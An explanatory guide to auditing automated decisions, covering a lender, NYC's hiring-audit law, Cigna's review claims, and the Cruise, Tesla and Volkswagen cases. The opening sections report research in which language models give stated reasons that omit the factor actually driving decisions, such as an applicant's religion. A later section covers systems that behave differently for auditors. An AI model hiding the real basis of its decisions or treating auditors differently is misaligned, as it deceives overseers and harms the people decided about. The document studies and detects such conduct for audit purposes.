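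where "recorded" is the share of preference-following answers whose reasoning contains the decision. If a model follows the preference in 50% of cases and records the decision in 60% of those, 20% of all its answers follow the preference with no written trace. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. The test measures what the reasoning reports and not what caused each answer, and the researchers wrote the tool calls in advance, so agents that choose their own tools may behave differently.

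### Loan decisions with an unstated factor

Planted hints are artificial, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in decisions much closer to the lender's. The researchers gave seven language models synthetic loan and university applications, and CVs for a software job. Another model suggested factors that might matter, and the researchers made two versions of each application that differed in one factor. They reported a factor as unstated if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and was cited in the reasoning for no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

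Two loan applications were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, and its reasoning never cited religion. In the refusal, it treated the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem. In the approval, it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

An auditor who read only the refusal would find a specific, plausible reason that matched the file. The debt ratio was real, and lenders do refuse people for high debts. The auditor would have to compare the refusal with the other version to see the fault.

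One pair of applications is still weak evidence, because the model might have changed its answer by chance. Over 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference too consistent to be chance. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Other unstated factors were unrelated to protected groups. For example, both Gemma models tested favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

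Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to favour certain factors, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85% of the secret preferences and never reported an open one as secret. However, it can find only factors that someone thinks to test, and the altered applications may differ from the originals in unintended ways. For example, changing a name can also suggest a different social class.

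Checking a model's reasoning for prejudice doesn't work well either. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning steps correlated with bias in the output at less than 0.6. Reasoning with no offensive content is therefore poor evidence that a decision was fair.

### Reading a model's internal activity

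If the written reasoning is incomplete, an auditor with access to the model might look at its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. Several tools translate these into words and can show, for instance, that the model represented the concept of religion while reading an application.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help to explain ordinary behaviour. They first collected unexpected responses and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 attempts to explain some computer code. When the researchers renamed two values in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

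They then showed another AI model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It made its predictions with and without three tools for reading activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and three families of predictor.

All three tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk and auditors had to find it. The new result is more relevant to the lender, whose model probably has no planted quirk. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

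An auditor can use the tools to get ideas about what to test. If a description mentions religion and the written reasoning doesn't, the auditor has a reason to change the applicant's religion and run the case again. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the model can simply make the edit and observe the result, which is much better evidence than the description. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost them about $1 to $2.

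### Testing a reason as a claim

A stated reason is a claim that an auditor can test. If high debt was a main reason for a refusal, the file should show high debt, the model should have used it, lowering the debt should improve the outcome, and no factor left out of the stated reasons should have mattered more.

The notice for application 20417 gave two reasons: high repayments relative to income and a recent missed payment. Both were in the bureau's report. In the replays, using the applicant's own figure for repayments added 15 points to the score, while removing the missed payment added only 3.

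The auditor next has to test the factors that the notice left out. If replacing the applicant's account age with the typical value raised her score by 9 points, account age mattered more than the missed payment. By that measure the notice omitted a main reason, and the auditor would count the omission as a deviation unless the lender's stated method supports a different ranking. The bureau's figure for repayments might also be wrong. The notice would then still describe what the model used, but the applicant would need her data corrected rather than a better explanation.

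For a language model, the auditor has to repeat each run. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 150 of 200 runs and gives high debt as the reason. When the auditor reduces the debt to a normal level, the model still recommends refusal in 144 of 200 runs. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4, so the test does not support the stated reason. If the auditor then restores the debt, rewrites the application in a more formal tone and gets only 80 refusals, the tone mattered far more than the debt, whatever reasoning the model gave.

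Some reasons are too vague to test this way. If a notice gives "overall credit profile" as the reason, no change to a single fact could contradict it. The auditor can reject this reason without running the model, because Regulation B requires specific reasons.

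## Checking claims about groups and about human review

An auditor can test the reasons for one refusal with one file, but claim C, that no group's approval rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's, depends on every application in the quarter. The lender will probably offer approval rates it has already calculated, but the auditor still needs the individual records to recalculate those rates and break them down by product or model version. The auditor also needs many records for claim B, because a single file rarely shows whether the reviewer was paying attention.

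### The impact ratio

Suppose the invented lender's applicants belong to two groups. It approved 6,200 of the 10,000 applicants in group X, or 62%, and 21,800 of the 30,000 in group Y, or 72.7%. Group X's impact ratio, which is its approval rate divided by group Y's, is about 0.85, so claim C passes.

The result is very different for refinancing, where a new loan pays off an old one:

| Applications | Group X approved | Group Y approved | Impact ratio |
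|---|---|---|---|
| Refinancing | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 7,000 of 10,000 (70%) | 0.57 |
| All other loans | 5,400 of 8,000 (67.5%) | 14,800 of 20,000 (74%) | 0.91 |
| Whole quarter | 6,200 of 10,000 (62%) | 21,800 of 30,000 (72.7%) | 0.85 |

If the lender published only the bottom row, its figures would be correct, but outsiders could not find the gap in refinancing. Claim C as worded covers the lender's approvals as a whole, so it still passes. To reach a ratio of 0.80 in refinancing too, the lender would have had to approve another 320 applicants from group X.

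The gap of 30 percentage points between the two refinancing approval rates is far too large to be chance, since its standard error is about 1.2 points. Chance is harder to rule out in smaller groups. If only ten people from group X had applied for refinancing and the lender had approved five, the ratio would be 0.71, and one more approval would raise it to 0.86. An auditor who divides the applications in enough ways will find some low ratios by chance, so it's best to choose the divisions before seeing the results and to report the number of applicants beside each ratio.

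### What a low ratio proves

A ratio of 0.57 shows that the lender approved refinancing much less often for group X than for group Y. It doesn't show why, or whether the lender broke the law. The 80% threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from US guidelines on hiring. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that it isn't the legal standard for discrimination even in hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

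A group's overall approval rate can be lower just because its members apply for different things. Suppose another lender approves 90% of secured loans and 50% of unsecured loans in both groups. Group X makes 1,000 secured and 9,000 unsecured applications, and group Y makes 15,000 of each. The overall approval rates are then 54% for X and 70% for Y, a ratio of 0.77.

To find the cause of the refinancing gap, the auditor can compare applicants from both groups who have similar incomes and debts. If the gap disappears, differences in income and debt probably explain it. If it remains, the auditor can check individual files for a fault. For example, the data preparation code might count repayments on the old loan as well as the new one, which would hurt group X more if its members had larger old loans.

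Even a gap in approval rates that the inputs fully explain may be unlawful, because an input can disadvantage a group without naming it. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged this about Earnest's use of schools' average default rates. A high ratio between two groups' approval rates does not prove fairness either, because the lender could approve equal shares of both groups and still wrongly refuse many creditworthy applicants from one of them.

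### Published summaries in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has been the main trial of requiring organisations to publish such ratios. It covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

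The published summary must give each group's selection rate and impact ratio, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 still complies. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

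For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each site. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore have to publish an audit of a tool that another can use without publishing one. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

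Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but this may reflect which audits employers publish more than how the tools perform. In a related study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have good reason to withhold a low ratio, because it could help someone sue them, and the city's fine might cost much less than a lawsuit.

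Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to early November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, partly because an audit contains many ratios and one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each.

### Faults that a summary can hide

The ratios in many of the 116 audits revealed little about the employer that posted them. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Some audits used test data instead of real applicants. In at least one of these, the auditor generated the scores with a random number function. Such scores should show almost no difference between groups, whatever the tool did.

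The median is also a poor cut-off, because employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.54 (70 ÷ 130). An auditor would need each candidate's score and the employer's cut-off to calculate the ratio for interviews.

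In 83% of the audits, some applicants were missing from the ratios because their race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the employer selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x applicants have no group data, the group's true selection rate is somewhere between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose the lender had another 1,000 applications without group data. If they all came from group X and the lender refused them all, the group's approval rate would be 6,200 out of 11,000, or 56.4%. Its impact ratio would be 0.78, and claim C would fail. In the New York audits that disclosed the number of applicants without group data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

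Individual records let the lender's auditor narrow the range, because they contain the outcomes of those 1,000 applications. Say the lender approved 700 and refused 300. The worst case for claim C is that all 300 refused applicants belong to group X and all 700 approved applicants belong to group Y. The ratio is then 0.82, so claim C passes whichever groups the applicants belong to.

The law also allows auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing ratios based on very few people, but in Wright and colleagues' sample it removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

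### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's Office published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same bias audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

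The 17 potential breaches concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm carries out such audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. Nobody had fully investigated these potential breaches, and one company could account for several of them. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published something, so neither review measured how many other employers should have done so.

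The city's staff had the same documents as the state's auditors but, according to DLA Piper, hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They relied mostly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that only two arrived during the period. The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

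The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review bias audits more thoroughly, check that employers renew them each year, and make more use of interviews, demonstrations and system documents. It declined to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential breaches the auditors had found. The commitments Timko and Schmidt list don't include recalculating any ratios from applicants' records.

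The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to prepare for more aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes an October 2026 City Council hearing at which Levine spoke. His strategy relies heavily on enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25*, passed in 2026, requires a study of how these tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create a city office for AI oversight with its own complaint portal.

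More staff could help the department find the faults it missed in published audits. To find employers that wrongly decided the law didn't apply to them, the department would have to examine how they use their tools.

### Is a cheap summary better than none?

Local Law 144 still has a reasonable defence. A table of ratios costs much less than a full audit and exposes no applicant's file. Wright and colleagues, who are critical of the law, think it helps most by making employers pause, measure outcomes and discuss whether they need the tool. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Without the law, outsiders would have had far fewer audits to examine, and the 53% with a low ratio would probably have stayed private.

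However, a weak summary can give false reassurance. One vendor wrote that its bias audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. The defence is convincing if people use a summary to decide where to look, but much less so if they treat it as a certificate. Some improvements would take little effort. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating a central public register, using a standard format and preserving old audits, which some employers had overwritten. An employer could also publish the number of applicants behind each ratio and base the audit on the cut-off it actually applies.

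### Signs of a real review

An employer makes a claim about human review when it says that Local Law 144 doesn't cover its tool because recruiters make the real decision. The lender makes a similar claim when it says that a person reviews each refusal close to the cut-off. A box marked "reviewed" does little to prove either claim. An auditor can learn more from how long reviewers took, what they opened, how often they disagreed with the system and whether their disagreement changed anything.

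The auditor needs to know what starts and stops the timer when software measures review time. Some software starts timing when the reviewer opens the file and stops when they enter a decision, so an hour's lunch break with the file open is counted as review time.

A record of what the reviewer opened is often better evidence, provided the lender also recorded what was on the screen. A reviewer who never opened the credit bureau's report can't have checked the figures in it, but may not have needed the report if the main screen already showed those figures.

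An auditor can easily calculate the rate of disagreement from the wrong cases. Claim B covers 2,400 refusals, which exclude any application that a reviewer approved against the model's recommendation. An auditor who looked only at the refusals might wrongly conclude that reviewers never changed a decision. The auditor should ask for every application that scored from 910 to 919. If there were 2,460 and reviewers approved 90 of them, the rate of disagreement would be 3.7%.

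If reviewers rarely disagree with the model, it could be because the model is usually right or because the reviewers usually agree without looking. Comparing reviewers helps distinguish these explanations. If other reviewers disagree with the model in 4% of cases, a reviewer who handles 200 similar cases has about a 0.03% chance of never disagreeing (0.96²⁰⁰). This assumes that the software assigns cases at random and that the reviewer is as likely as the others to find a mistake.

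Finally, the auditor compares what reviewers decided with what the lender did. If reviewers approved 90 applications and the lender approved only 60 of them, it refused the other 30 against the reviewers' decisions. A manager may have had good reasons, or the software may have failed to apply the reviewer's decision. Those 30 refusals still meet claim B, because the lender promised only a review, not that it would follow the reviewer's decision.

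### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, a large US health insurer, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether it will pay for a test or treatment given the diagnosis on the claim. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one described doing 50 in ten seconds.

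The average alone wouldn't prove that nobody read the files, especially as the article doesn't explain how Cigna measured the time. But Cigna also counted how many cases each doctor handled, and those counts support the same conclusion without relying on measured times. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. At about 160 working hours a month, that is less than ten seconds per claim, even for a doctor who did nothing else. The former executive who helped create the system also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

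Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The former executive defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. If the rule was right for a claim, a doctor who read the file might have reached the same result.

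Cigna was wrong to deny at least one claim. One patient, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for it and rejected his appeal, partly because his records contained no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. This one case can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The number of successful appeals wouldn't either, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

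Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse the company of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the lawsuit but let the rest continue. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let it continue because Cigna's own requirements call for a doctor to evaluate the need for care, which made the company's description of its procedure the standard for judging its conduct.

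Three of the six plaintiffs couldn't pursue the claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna submitted an affidavit from one of its medical staff on this point. A record of the process used for each denial would have been better evidence for both sides.

In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. One named plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other policyholders. An earlier order set the trial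 for 30 November 2027, so whether the reviews were real could remain unresolved for at least another year. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Testing claim B

Suppose the lender's written procedure defines a review as opening the application file and entering a decision before the notice goes out. If a computer checks both steps for every logged refusal, the results might be:

| What the records show | Refusals |
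|---|---|
| No log entry, because the refusal is among the 180 missing ones | 36 |
| Refusal logged, but no review entry | 24 |
| Review entered after the notice went out | 20 |
| Review entered in time, but file never opened | 220 |
| File opened and decision entered in time | 2,100 |
| Total | 2,400 |

The 36 is an estimate, since nobody has the scores of the missing refusals. Under the lender's procedure, 300 refusals, or 12.5%, are deviations. If the records are accurate, 240 of those refusals prove that claim B is false. The other 60 are weaker evidence, because someone may have reviewed those applications without recording it, but the lender can't show that anyone did.

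The remaining 2,100 passed the test, but suppose that 300 of those reviews took less than ten seconds. Some may have been genuine. The reviewer might have read the file that morning, waited for a document and reopened the file only to enter the decision. One fact, such as a bankruptcy the week before, might have been enough to decide the case immediately. Or a reviewer might have read 50 files over two hours and then entered all the decisions together.

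The auditor can check these explanations against the records. Evidence that the reviewer had opened the file earlier would support the first, and a decisive fact in the file would support the second. If a reviewer entered 50 decisions in a minute and had opened none of the files before then, it's hard to believe that anyone read them. The auditor can also add up each reviewer's cases and compare the total with the hours worked, as with Cigna's doctors.

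The auditor can then test whether the quick reviews missed anything. An independent reviewer examines 100 randomly chosen refusals with quick reviews and 100 with slower ones, without knowing the model's score or which group each file came from. Suppose the independent reviewer would have approved 18 of the quickly reviewed applications and five of the slowly reviewed ones. The difference of 13 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The quick reviewers probably missed good reasons to approve, unless the software had sent them harder cases. If the figures were six and five, the auditor would have little evidence that speed did any harm, but still wouldn't know whether the quick reviewers had read the files.

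The lender could test the reviewers more directly by adding 40 invented applications to their normal work, each with an obvious error, such as an annual income recorded as a monthly one. Catching 35 would show that the reviewers are reading the files, while catching only three would reveal a serious problem, even if every review lasted six minutes. However, the test measures how reviewers work now, and they may have been more or less careful during the quarter that claim B covers.

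## Comparing the organisation's account with outside evidence

Most of the tests so far depend on records that the lender wrote or stored. An auditor needs outside evidence when the lender controls both its own account and everything the auditor could compare it with. For example, if the lender's software stored one version of each refusal notice and sent another, every stored notice could match the calculated reasons. The auditor could find the fault only by checking a copy held by somebody else.

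Outside evidence also matters when the company's own staff write the report on an accident, and when a system may treat an auditor differently from an ordinary user. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence from the company alone. But an auditor doesn't need outside evidence for every check, and can verify the lender's arithmetic using only the lender's figures.

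### Where to find it

| Source | Example | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records held by other parties | The credit bureau's copy of a report | Whether the lender changed what it received | The other party may refuse to help |
| Data recovered from a device | The computer from a crashed car | What the system detected before the crash | Needs the device and an expert |
| Data given by users | Refusal notices that applicants kept | What people actually received | People with complaints are more likely to take part |
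| Test accounts | A new account on a video platform, with a stated age of 13 | What the live system does for a known profile | The account may not behave like a real user |
| Collected public outputs | Search results that a program downloads every day | What the public sees | Doesn't include the system's private inputs |

Suppose the auditor picks 300 refused applicants at random from the email service's list and asks each for a copy of the notice they received. Sixty reply, and three of their notices give different reasons from the lender's stored copies. If the email service's copies confirm that the three notices are genuine, the lender's stored copies are unreliable. The auditor still can't conclude that 5% of all stored copies are wrong, because applicants who found their notice puzzling may have been more likely to reply.

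Users can also ask a company for their own data and pass it on. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the information the company sent CK showed very good credit standing, which conflicted with the phone operator's refusal.

An auditor who uses test accounts chooses the input, so two accounts can differ in a single detail. This works better for a video platform than for a lender. A false loan application may be a crime, and it could appear on a real person's credit file. The auditor would need permission, and staff who knew about the test might handle those applications more carefully.

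Public outputs are easiest to use when the requirement is simple. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes a program that visits a website, clicks on nothing and checks whether the site stores a cookie recording the visitor's consent. One such cookie proves a fault, because the visitor never consented. Many platforms also have an official programming interface, or API, through which researchers' software can request data. According to *Web Scraping for Research* (2024), researchers sometimes use undocumented ones instead, but they may misread the data because nothing explains what each field means.

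### Cruise's reports and its video

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The taxi's cameras recorded all of this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with one of them. According to the report, staff received a link to the full 45-second video at 6:28 the next morning. More than 100 employees learned about the dragging before the company met officials that day.

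The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, required a written report within one day of Cruise learning about the crash and an update on the tenth day. The reports had to describe events before, during and after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* sets out what Cruise wrote:

- The report of 3 October left out everything the taxi did after it first stopped.
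- The report of 11 October left it out again.
- The report of 3 November was the first to describe the dragging.

NHTSA received the video on 3 October, before the first written report. Anyone who compared the two could have found the omission that day.

Two California regulators had to wait longer for the full video:

| Regulator | What happened on 3 October | Full video received |
|---|---|---|
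| NHTSA | Cruise held a video call but didn't mention the dragging, and the part of the video that showed it failed to play | 3 October |
| Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise showed a video at a meeting; the two sides disagree about how much of it | 13 October |
| Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Cruise described the crash by phone and left out the dragging | 19 October |

The DMV stated in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the later movement from another government agency. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the DMV the complete video several times. The California Highway Patrol, which had also attended the meeting, supported the DMV's account. Quinn Emanuel thought that Cruise had played the full video or tried to, but a forensic review could not establish which video the DMV saw.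 The DMV could have avoided this dispute by taking a copy of the file at the meeting and recording its hash.

The CPUC checked one of Cruise's public statements against its own records. On 24 October Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with all three regulators, including the full video. In the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the CPUC alleged that this was misleading. According to its records, Cruise did not mention the dragging in a phone call on 3 October, the CPUC requested the video on 5 October, and Cruise delivered it on 19 October. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the CPUC had declined an offer to see the full video.

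The consequences for Cruise were:

- The DMV suspended its permit to operate driverless cars on 24 October 2023.
- The CPUC fined it $112,500 in 2024. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. According to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*, the company had first offered $75,000.
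- It agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.
- It agreed in November 2024 to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the three-year agreement.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intentionally misled regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things. But in the criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

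An auditor should treat a report that a company commissions as part of the company's own account. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors for its report, but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the report omits General Motors' internal discussions. The report is still valuable because it includes evidence that damaged Cruise. For example, notes from a meeting before the NHTSA call record a company lawyer's view that the taxi's second movement was the "biggest issue".

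Outsiders could have discovered the dragging without Cruise's help. On the morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer warned colleagues that people could compare the company's video from before the impact with a social media video showing where the taxi ended up. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician told its reporter about it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He reached down for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the parked vehicle.

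Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. They wanted the "collision snapshot", the data that Autopilot had saved around the time of the crash, but Tesla said it could not find it. The plaintiffs' lawyers had the car's Autopilot computer, so they hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. According to Particle News, he advised them not to switch the computer on and worked from an offline copy of its contents. This is sound practice because a computer can overwrite old data as it starts up.

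He found the snapshot within minutes. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes a *Washington Post* report that the data was marked for deletion and that the computer held confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. The Spokesman-Review reports that Tesla later told the court the data had been on its own servers all along. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the company said it had mistakenly believed the data wasn't there.

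The recovered data reportedly showed that the system had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles an hour, a car travels about 91 feet per second, so these distances correspond to roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The data is strong evidence that the system detected both, but doesn't by itself establish that the car could have stopped in time.

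On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame for the crash (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and Tesla's share at $43 million, then added $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). These findings do not address whether Tesla deliberately withheld the data.

Tesla called the verdict wrong and said the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day. It had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). After the verdict, it asked the judge for a new trial or a much smaller award. The judge upheld the verdict, according to the legal services company Neural IT's *$243 Million Tesla Autopilot Fatal Crash Verdict*.

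As of July 2026, the case was before a federal appeals court. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the $200 million to three times the compensation.

If an organisation says that data is missing, the auditor should test that claim like any other. They can ask where the system sends copies, who searched each place and what they searched for. If the device still exists, the auditor should ask the organisation to preserve it before anyone restarts or repairs it.

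### What a vehicle regulator demands for each incident

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) breaks traffic laws, for example by running red lights or entering the wrong lane. Despite its name, FSD requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2.88 million vehicles.

On 3 December 2025 the regulator sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a good model for a request for individual records. For every related complaint, report, claim or lawsuit, Tesla had to provide:

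- its own file number, the type of item, the date of the report, the numbers of any matching complaint or crash report at NHTSA, and any related tests or studies
- the owner's name and contact details
- the vehicle's identification number, model, year and mileage, and its count of ignition cycles
- the versions of the vehicle software, FSD and the map data at the time, and whether the owner had bought FSD, subscribed to it or had a free trial
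- the date, local time, city, state and coordinates of the incident
- the type of traffic violation, whether it happened at a railway crossing, and which automated system was on
- whether the car alerted the driver or told the driver to take over immediately, how long before the violation it first did so, and how fast it was going
- whether anyone alleged a crash or property damage, and the number of alleged injuries and deaths

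Tesla also had to hand over the vehicle logs, videos, images, police reports and other documents for each item. For each crash, it had to give its view of the cause and of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. It also had to supply a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, of what the system perceived, whether that was accurate, what it planned to do, what information it gave the driver and how the driver steered or braked.

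NHTSA could check some of these answers because it already had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. If Tesla's list left out one of the 62 complaints, the regulator could ask why. Matching the lender's log with the email service's list is the same kind of check. NHTSA also told Tesla to describe in detail how it had searched for incidents, so that a narrow search would be easier to detect.

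The regulator asked separately for the number of miles driven with FSD on and off. Without those figures, it could not tell whether a rise in incidents meant that the system had become worse or that people were using it more.

Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the mileage data and other usage figures to 23 February. An incomplete, inaccurate or late answer could cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In another inquiry, into late crash reports, NHTSA asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each incident. Investigators could check those dates against an owner's email or a police letter.

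The request covers event data recorders too. These devices save a short record of a crash, and most new cars have one. US regulations specify what a recorder must store if a car has one:

- the car's speed, throttle position and use of the brakes in the last five seconds before the crash
- the change in speed during the crash
- whether the driver wore a seat belt, and when the front airbags opened

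A 2024 amendment lengthened the recorded period before a crash to 20 seconds for future vehicles. The required data doesn't include whether a driver-assistance system was on or what its cameras detected. An investigator can use the recorder to check the speed in the manufacturer's log, but needs the log to find out what the automated system did.

### Systems that treat auditors differently

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. Researchers from West Virginia University measured exhaust on ordinary roads and found that two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the legal limit, although these models passed the official laboratory test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognised the test and turned on the full pollution controls only then, and Volkswagen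 admitted it. More laboratory tests would have given the same false result, so the road measurements were essential.

A company could do something similar with an official interface that it provides for auditors. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, propose comparing that interface with the live service. "Fairwashing" here means making a discriminatory system look fair to an auditor. Their method has four steps:

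1. The auditor sends cases to the official interface and calculates the impact ratio from its answers.
2. The auditor collects decisions from the service that ordinary users see.
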